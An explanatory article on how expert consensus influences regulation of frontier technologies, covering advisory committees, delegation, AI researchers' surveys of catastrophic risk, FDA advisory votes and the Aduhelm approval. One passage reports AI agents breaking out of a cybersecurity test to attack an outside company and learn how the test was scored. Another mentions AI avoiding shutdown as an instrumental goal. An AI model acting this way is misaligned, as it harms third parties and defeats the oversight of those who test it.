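# How expert consensus on technical risks influences government regulation of frontier technologies

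## What is an expert consensus, and how does it reach a government?

An expert consensus is agreement among most of the people qualified to judge a stated claim. Governments depend on such agreement most when they regulate frontier technologies, such as nuclear reactors in the 1950s or the most capable AI models today, because these technologies are too new to have much of a record of how they fail. Few ministers or legislators can check a technical warning themselves, and the people who can check it usually have no power to make law. Some warnings that nearly all experts agreed on led to binding rules, as the one about the ozone layer did. Governments shelved others or dismissed the advisers who gave them. Any explanation of the difference has to start with exactly what the experts agreed on and whether the person they told had any power to act.

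### Agreement on what?

Experts can agree that a hazard exists, agree on how probable and severe the harm is, or agree on what a government should do about it. A high level of agreement on one of these is very weak evidence of agreement on the others.

Suppose a company starts to sell a hydrogen boiler for houses, and a ministry asks 100 combustion engineers three questions about it. Ninety-five agree that a leak in a closed room can cause an explosion. They disagree about how many explosions a year the country should expect once a million homes have the boiler: 30 say fewer than one, 45 say between one and ten, and 25 say more than ten. They are evenly split on what the ministry should do. Fifty want a ban until the maker redesigns the valve, and 50 would allow sales with a gas sensor and a yearly inspection.

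A newspaper could truthfully report that 95% of experts warn of the boiler, but that would not help the minister choose between the ban and the sensor. More research might not help either. Two engineers who both expect five explosions a year can disagree about whether cheaper heating is worth that many, and an engineer has no more standing than a tenant on that question. Experts can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the odds of an explosion. All 100, including the sceptics, might back a sensor that costs almost nothing.

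Documents on AI need the same careful reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises the research priorities that AI researchers from many countries agree on. Its contributors add that scientific progress is not enough to manage the risks and may not be the main bottleneck. A researcher can endorse that agenda and hold any view on licensing laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, has contributors who "differ on some points". They describe the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but thinner for some other risks. The strength of agreement can therefore vary from claim to claim, even within one document.

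### Seven routes to a decision

Experts reach governments in several ways, and the routes differ in who stands at the end of them.

| Route | Who hears the expert | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | The agency or president that the committee serves | The agency head or the president |
| Scientific assessment | Governments in general | Legislature, agency or head of government, though none has to |
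| Testimony | A committee of the legislature | The legislature |
| Staff expertise | The agency head or legislator who employs the expert | The agency, by regulation, or the legislature, by statute |
| Lobbying | Whichever official agrees to a meeting | That official's agency or chamber |
| Open letter | The press and the public | Nobody directly; the legislature or head of government if pressure builds |
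| Public resignation | The press and the legislature | The legislature, or the head of government |

The advisory committee is the most formal of these, at least in the United States, where the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most such committees. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year, including 264 at the health department and three at the housing department. Members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints and must generally meet in public. Federal officials make the final decision on every recommendation.

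How easily a committee can be closed depends on who created it. Under the current rules in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency head may close a committee that the agency chose to create, but not one that a statute or presidential directive requires. Most committees also expire after two years unless someone renews them or a statute sets a different term. The same rules exempt meetings where officials want individual opinions rather than a collective recommendation, and meetings with trade associations or advocacy groups that have already formed their views. This has the slightly odd effect that an official can hear from a lobbyist without following the act's requirements for balance and openness, which apply when experts advise as a body.

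A scientific assessment has more authors but less power to make a government respond, because it usually has no single addressee with a duty to reply. More than 100 independent experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a large machine-learning conference take the lead in forming such a consensus. That might settle who speaks for the field, but it would not give anyone a duty to respond.

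Staff experts, by contrast, draft the rule, but few people outside the agency know their names. By 1983, scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15% of the US government's white-collar workforce, compared with 6% outside government, according to National Science Foundation figures cited in *Introduction* by the political scientist Peter Haas (1992).

An expert who resigns from a government agency in public gives up the chance to press it from inside. Political scientists call such a resignation a costly signal, which is credible because an insincere person would be unlikely to make that sacrifice. TechTarget's *RFK Jr. removes all 17 members of vaccine advisory committee* recounts that a co-leader of a working group on COVID-19 vaccines at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) resigned in June 2025, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued vaccine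 recommendations before the agency's advisory committee had given its own. More senior officials resigned when Kennedy's department fired the CDC's director. The Daily Beast's *Outspoken RFK Jr. Critic Abruptly Pulled From FDA Vaccine Committee* reported that they publicly warned Kennedy's policies would lead to deaths.

### Delegation, and what legislators keep

Technocracy is government in which technical experts make the decisions or largely determine them. None of the seven routes is technocracy, because someone other than the experts makes the final decision in each. Delegation comes closer to technocracy. A legislature passes a law that leaves part of the policy to an agency, and the agency's regulations have the force of law.

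Legislators are usually said to delegate to agencies because they lack technical knowledge. *Delegation to Nonexperts* gives the example of clean drinking water, which we want without expecting legislators to spend years studying water chemistry first. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, give a more political explanation, comparing the US Congress to a firm that can either make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise, and members trade favours in the process. Leaving the details to an agency avoids these problems, but the agency may pursue its own aims. On this theory, legislators want re-election above all, so they delegate up to the point where the political drawbacks of the two methods balance.

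Congress delegates airline safety because the subject requires expertise, legislators get no credit for preventing crashes, and everyone notices when one happens. Congress and the executive also want much the same outcome. Congress delegates much less on tax, because a legislator can give a well-organised industry a tax break and take credit for it. Only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority.

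Legislators who delegate still keep a good deal of control. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) coded 257 important US laws of the postwar period. On average, 28% of a law's major provisions gave discretion to the executive. Some 79% of the laws prescribed procedures for making rules, 55% imposed reporting duties, half set time limits, half set spending limits and 32% restricted appointments. Congress also keeps the basic decision, as in US air-quality law. In the Clean Air Act, Congress set the aim of protecting public health "with an adequate margin of safety". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the permitted level of each pollutant, and an advisory committee of mostly academic scientists tells the agency what the evidence supports.

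Congress has occasionally gone further. By the late 1980s many members wanted to close surplus military bases, but none wanted to lose one at home. Under a 1988 law, a twelve-member commission drew up a list of bases to close. The secretary of defense could accept or reject the whole list but not edit it. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within 45 working days. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and the House voted the disapproval motion down by a wide margin. Congress had to act to stop the list, whereas officials can block an ordinary advisory committee's advice by ignoring it. Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that Congress chose this design to improve the quality of the decisions. It let members avoid bargaining among themselves over closures without giving the Defense Department full control.

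Other scholars dispute how much of this is about expertise. *Delegating for Trust* raises the puzzle of why Congress does not invest in its own capacity, and suggests that Congress may delegate to borrow the credibility of agency procedures, which are open and require agencies to give reasons. In Fox and Jordan's model of elections, in *Delegation and accountability*, a politician can gain plausible deniability by handing a decision to an expert bureaucrat. Under what Bendor, Glazer and Hammond call the ally principle, in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*, a boss delegates to subordinates with similar goals. The laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied fit that principle, because Congress delegated less and attached more constraints when the other party held the presidency, so whether experts are given a decision depends on more than its technical difficulty.

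An agency can regulate only where a statute gives it power. If no statute covers a hazard, even an agency head who is persuaded by the experts' warning can do little more than pass it on to the legislature.

### Epistemic communities

Haas's essay opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization* and gave the field its best-known concept, the epistemic community. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy enterprise, which is a set of problems to which they apply their skills for the sake of human welfare. They need not be natural scientists.

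The last bond distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession, whose members may share causal beliefs without sharing policy aims. In Haas's scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians could form an epistemic community because they also agree on what their economics is for. Interest groups share policy aims but lack an agreed body of knowledge. By Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. His theory is therefore about experts who already largely agree on what to do. Evidence that such groups sway governments does not show that a profession can do so when its members agree only that a hazard exists.

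Haas argues that politicians listen to experts because they are uncertain, meaning that they lack either information about their situation or the general knowledge needed to foresee what their options would lead to. After a shock, or in a field nobody in office understands, leaders may not know which policy serves their interests or who their allies will be, though most theories of politics assume that leaders know their interests and pursue them. Their old routines may also stop working. They turn to specialists, who explain what causes what, and that explanation can change what the leaders take their own interests to be. If members of the community then get posts inside ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. It therefore seems that a warning carries most weight early, before the parties who would have to pay for acting on it know how much it would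 cost them.

Haas acknowledged that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame later. They may also cite the data in support of a "wait and watch" policy and leave the matter to their successors. When experts split into camps, issues have tended to be settled on political merits. Earlier research had found that scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. A study of the postwar economic settlement in Haas's own volume concluded that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from the turmoil of politics.

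The evidence for the theory is also thin. The 1992 volume covered five epistemic communities and two similar groups. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later work had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and studied single cases. A single case can show how advice reached a government, but not how often advice fails to get there. It is also unclear how united a community has to be. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argued that the American specialists who promoted nuclear arms control were several factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals, but it still gave them a key role in spreading the idea.

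### How far a warning gets

"The government listened" can mean anything from a polite meeting to a fine. It helps to split the uptake of a warning into five steps:

1. **Heard.** Someone with power to act receives the warning, in a report, a briefing or testimony.
2. **On the agenda.** A legislature, agency or head of government takes it up as a matter for decision.
3. **Proposed as a rule.** A legislator introduces a bill, or an agency publishes a draft regulation.
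4. **Adopted as a binding rule.** The bill becomes law or the regulation takes effect.
5. **Enforced.** Officials or courts apply the rule, and breaking it costs something.

The air-pollution committee's recent advice reached the fourth step. Its members recommended a tighter standard for fine particles, and in 2024 the EPA adopted stricter limits, the first update in more than a decade, according to NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* (2025). A voluntary pledge by companies does not reach this step, however many sign it.

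An override is a decision against a clear expert view. Suppose that 95 of the 100 engineers had backed a ban on the hydrogen boiler. A minister could reject the advice by allowing sales, delay acting on it by ordering two more years of study on a question the engineers have already answered, or weaken it by requiring only a warning label. The minister could also replace the engineers with others who see no danger.

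Replacing expert advisers has become common in the United States. In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and named eight successors two days later, as The Conversation's *RFK Jr.'s shakeup of vaccine advisory committee raises worries about scientific integrity* (2025) describes. He said that he was restoring public trust. Administrations of both parties have replaced advisers at the EPA. The first Trump administration dismissed members of the air-pollution committee, the Biden administration replaced the members of that committee and of the agency's science board in 2021, and the second Trump administration dismissed the members of both in January 2025. The Biden and second Trump administrations each said that they were repairing damage done by the previous administration. A change of membership alone is therefore weak evidence that a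 government has overridden its experts. Identifying an override also requires knowing what the old members had advised and what happened to that advice.

Closing a committee is harder still to classify. The second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Texas Public Radio's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026). The White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". One of them, on long COVID, never met. Closing it overrode no advice, because its members had not yet given any, but it did remove a route by which advice might have reached the government.

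Inaction needs the same scrutiny. In the original boiler case, 95% of the engineers warned of explosions, but they were split evenly between a ban and a sensor, so a minister who chose the sensor would not have overridden a consensus. If the engineers had asked for two more years of tests, a minister who waited would have been following their advice.

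## Do AI experts agree about the risks of advanced AI?

AI researchers agree on less than the engineers in the boiler example did. Most want more safety research, and most worry about at least some harms, such as deepfakes. But their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 0% to 100%, and they split almost evenly on whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

No register of AI experts exists, so survey researchers must decide who counts as one. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 2023 results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a December 2024 round but was not published until September 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues,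 2026) reports on an international panel run largely from MIT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a standing panel that makes forecasts about AI. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates why experts' views differ so much.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
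| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 authors from six venues, 15% of those contacted | Dates of AI milestones, odds of extinction, best pace of progress |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 1,580 authors from the same six venues; 10% of those contacted replied | Nearly the same questions |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts from research, industry, government and civil society | Likelihood and severity of 24 risks by 2030, and who should deal with them |
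| Forecasting Research Institute | A panel of experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison | Dates of measurable AI milestones |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Familiarity with safety concepts, and reactions to arguments about risk |

### Most researchers want more safety research

In the latest AI Impacts round, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The share was 47% in 2016. A separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%, and AI Impacts found 70% in 2023. Most of the rise therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

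This is fairly wide agreement on a modest claim. The 2021 survey described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who finds talk of extinction absurd could easily want more work of that kind. Researchers also have little reason to oppose a bigger research budget.

How widely experts agree that a hazard exists depends a lot on the hazard. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario behind most warnings of extinction. Field asked a broader question, and 78% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

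### The odds of a catastrophe

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for this wording, from 1,321 answers. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

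The median estimate is 10%, but researchers disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% expected machines that outperform people at every task to do more good than harm, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

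Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which is designed to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and can revise their ratings in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group. Experts who misread a definition can correct their mistake, so any disagreement that remains after several rounds is more likely to be real.

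The panel went through three rounds in late 2025. Each member rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise. Assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, and four other risks also stayed above 10%.

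These probabilities are for outcomes much milder than extinction, although they sound worse than the extinction estimates. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or comparable damage to things like privacy and democracy. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the study found a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm, but the panel never estimated a combined probability. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

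The Forecasting Research Institute asks about events it can later check. In spring 2026, its median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Individual forecasts again vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Experts who differ this much on what AI will be able to do are bound to differ on how much harm it could cause.

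Experts may also disagree because some are unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use the same means to reach them, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. Field found that respondents fell into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

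Worrying about AI may lead people to read about it, rather than the other way round, so we can't conclude that sceptics are less worried simply because they haven't done the reading. A result in AI Impacts' *FAQ* also fits badly with Field's. In 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. The *FAQ*'s sample was much larger than Field's, but having thought about a subject is not quite the same as knowing its concepts.

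### Remedies

AI Impacts also asked researchers what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster rate, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The answers were similar in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, where about 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, the only clear shift between the two rounds.

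Opinion may have moved since. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, a month after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, which would make a majority for some kind of slowdown. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace. The survey is weak evidence of a trend because the sample is small and the question was different.

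The Delphi panel came closer to agreeing on who should act. Its members gave most of the responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus when 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. That test is fairly generous, because a consensus with a median of 4 could include both experts who thought a developer "moderately" responsible and experts who thought it "primarily" responsible.

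The panel did not agree on what those actors should do. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" safeguards vague and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The experts also did not agree on where to start. Each could name three top concerns, but only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

Broadly, agreement is widest on safety research, weaker on the odds of catastrophe and weakest on remedies. But safety research is itself a cheap remedy, while slowing all AI development is about the most expensive one anyone could propose. Like the boiler engineers with their cheap sensor, AI researchers may agree on safety research simply because it costs little. Support for rules of middling cost, such as compulsory incident reports, could be much wider than support for a slowdown. It is also hard to say whether an even split on the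 pace of development is weaker agreement than estimates of the odds of catastrophe that range from 0% to 100%.

### How a survey can create or hide a consensus

Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience almost the same extinction question that researchers had answered in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Small changes in the question and two more years of AI progress could explain some of the gap, but people who go to a talk on AI risk in their free time are unlikely to be typical.

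Critics suspect a milder version of the same problem in the AI Impacts surveys. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI might never have opened the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitations do not mention risk, that it pays people to take part and that 95% of those who answered a question in 2023 reached the end. Its best evidence is the 5% estimate from people who had barely thought about the subject, because committed worriers cannot have produced it. Bias is still possible when 85% or 90% of the people contacted do not reply, but this evidence makes it hard to believe that the true median is close to zero.

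The surveys probably miss some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are likely to be under-represented. Palisade Research, a non-profit, instead filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about half. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts and ended up with too many members of safety teams, so the interviews show that some insiders are very worried but can't be used to estimate how many.

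Survey answers depend about as much on the wording of the questions as on who is sampled. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected every occupation to be automatable only by 2098, 56 years later, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Open questions can also make a concern look rare. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still worry more about deepfakes.

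Reporting mistakes can also misrepresent what experts believe. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as the probability the experts gave to rapid progress, although the question had asked them to predict the panel's future opinion. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

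Individual experts' numbers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Irving's 50% had no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even one person's numbers can vary with the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% for an AI catastrophe, while NDTV quotes him as saying it is not unreasonable to put the chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, at 10%. Quoting these figures side by side makes the experts look more divided than they may be, since they were not all answering the same question.

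### What a signature commits a person to

Joint statements avoid some of these problems, because everyone who signs has at least seen the same words. But a list of signatures has no response rate, so outsiders don't know how many people refused to sign.

The most famous of these texts is one sentence long. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Because the statement was so short, people who agreed on little else could sign it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put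 it at 90%, without either endorsing a particular law.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is a very long document. Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Its disclaimer warns that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The people listed as contributors therefore do not necessarily accept every finding. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that its experts still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. Governments can use such reports as a guide to the evidence, but should be careful about citing them as a settled expert judgment.

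The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting that updated a text from the year before. Three lead writers drafted it under a steering committee. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Getting American and Chinese rivals to contribute to one document is quite an achievement, and the subject helped, since companies can share much technical safety research while giving up little competitive advantage. The contributors say it is not a policy document.

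In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) and others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An intelligence explosion is very fast progress in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Co-writing a paper is a stronger commitment than signing one sentence, because co-authors normally answer for the whole argument. But the title asks a hypothetical question, and a person can help work out what an intelligence explosion would mean while thinking that one is unlikely.

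### Why some experts think the risk is small

The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and puts the risk at effectively zero. He argues that language models, which learn mainly from text, lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence would need. He expects that engineers will have to invent other kinds of systems and can build limits into them as they develop them. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want to dominate anyone.

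One reply is that AI can do harm without seeking power. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people are handing AI more and more decisions, including whom to kill in war. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack is evidence against assuming that limits on AI systems will hold by default, but it is far from showing that AI could cause human extinction.

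The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models. He thinks they reason unreliably and does not expect them to lead to general intelligence soon. Although he can fairly be counted as a sceptic about extinction, he asked the US Senate in 2023 to regulate AI, largely because he feared what people would do with systems that are powerful and unreliable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will matter a great deal but expect its effects to arrive slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to put to good use. They argue that hospitals and banks will also need time to adopt AI, and that society can use that time to fix problems as they appear. The obvious counterargument is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the research that improves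 it, since an AI company can use its models for its own research without waiting for other industries to adopt them. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether AI would speed up research that much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the risk seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for producing such estimates. Grace does not claim that her respondents' forecasts are reliable, but she argues that policy is always a bet on the future and that many informed people often guess better than whoever is in charge. Whether such unreliable estimates can justify regulation depends partly on values.

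Other critics question the scenarios. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody could prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that making a virus takes the right ingredients in the right order at the right temperature, and that most attempts would fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter AI could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. That would give the AI someone to do the work, but it does not really answer Xing's point that even skilled people usually fail.

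Some experts decline to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. In November 2026, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, while others called the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group said too little is known to make any estimate, so a minister who averaged the replies would have to leave them out.

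## How often do governments follow advice on which experts nearly all agree?

In a few fields, both the expert advice and the government's decision are on record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does what its outside advisers recommend between 78% and 88% of the time, depending on the study, and follows them more often when they are united. Between 2001 and 2015, European fisheries ministers set catch limits for fish stocks above the level scientists advised in about seven cases out of ten. Both records cover only advice that a government had asked for, so they don't show how often governments act on warnings they didn't request.

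### The US drug regulator

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. A committee usually meets in public for a day, hears from the company and from FDA staff, and votes on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes the decision itself.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 committee votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The agency followed 78% of them. It was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of the remaining cases, largely because committees vote yes much more often than no, so there are more yes votes to depart from. The agency departed from favourable and unfavourable recommendations at nearly the same rate, 23% and 19%, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes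 against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at all 409 meetings of the prescription drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. For new drugs, they checked for agreement one year after the vote and again in November 2022:

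| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The second column has fewer votes because Daval and colleagues dropped eight that a later committee vote had replaced.

After one year, the FDA had followed yes votes and no votes about equally often. By 2022 it had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when a company may have had new trial results, so the FDA was not necessarily overriding its advisers. In a commentary, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter concluded from the later figures that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (quoted in Craven 2023, *FDA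 follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). The one-year figures don't fit that conclusion very well, but the FDA rarely asked its advisers to look at any new evidence, and held a second vote on only eight drugs.

Votes on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a drug's label or taking the drug off the market, most resemble a warning about a technology already in use. The FDA's record on these votes is worse. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that the FDA went against 13 of the 27 safety votes in Zhang's sample, in 12 cases by failing to take the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found agreement in 23 of 26 safety votes, but they allowed the FDA more time to act and left out medical devices. With so few votes, it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

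Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to follow a committee when a larger share of its members voted with the majority, as BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* (2019) explains. Press coverage, members' conflicts of interest and speeches by the public made no detectable difference. The FDA also went against a divided committee in 2019, when it approved the cancer drug Xpovio after its advisers had voted 8–5 to wait for more data. When the FDA disagrees with its advisers, it is usually stricter than they are, but in this case it was more lenient.

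How often a committee is unanimous depends partly on how it votes. Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another, and about 45% of votes were unanimous. The FDA then had them vote simultaneously, and the share fell to 26%. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which analyses transcripts of 563 meetings, attributes most of the fall to wider-ranging discussion before the vote. The committees' advice also seems to have improved, because fewer of the drugs they recommended went on to need a severe warning or leave the market. Some of the earlier unanimous votes were therefore probably less reliable than they seemed.

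### Aduhelm

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that none of the 11 voting members of its advisory committee had recommended. Biogen, the drug's maker, had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. It then reanalyzed the data with FDA staff. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), investigators for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in one year. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee's November 2020 meeting, even though FDA statisticians had doubts about the data. The advisory committee did not accept that one successful trial was enough when the other had failed.

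In April 2021 an internal FDA council also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm reduces amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brain, and the FDA accepted this as the measure. It approved the drug in June after about three weeks of review under this route, without asking the committee about the change.

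The switch did not address the advisers' objection that nobody had shown the drug to help patients, but it allowed the FDA to say that it had never granted the approval they voted against. Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the Daval study, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

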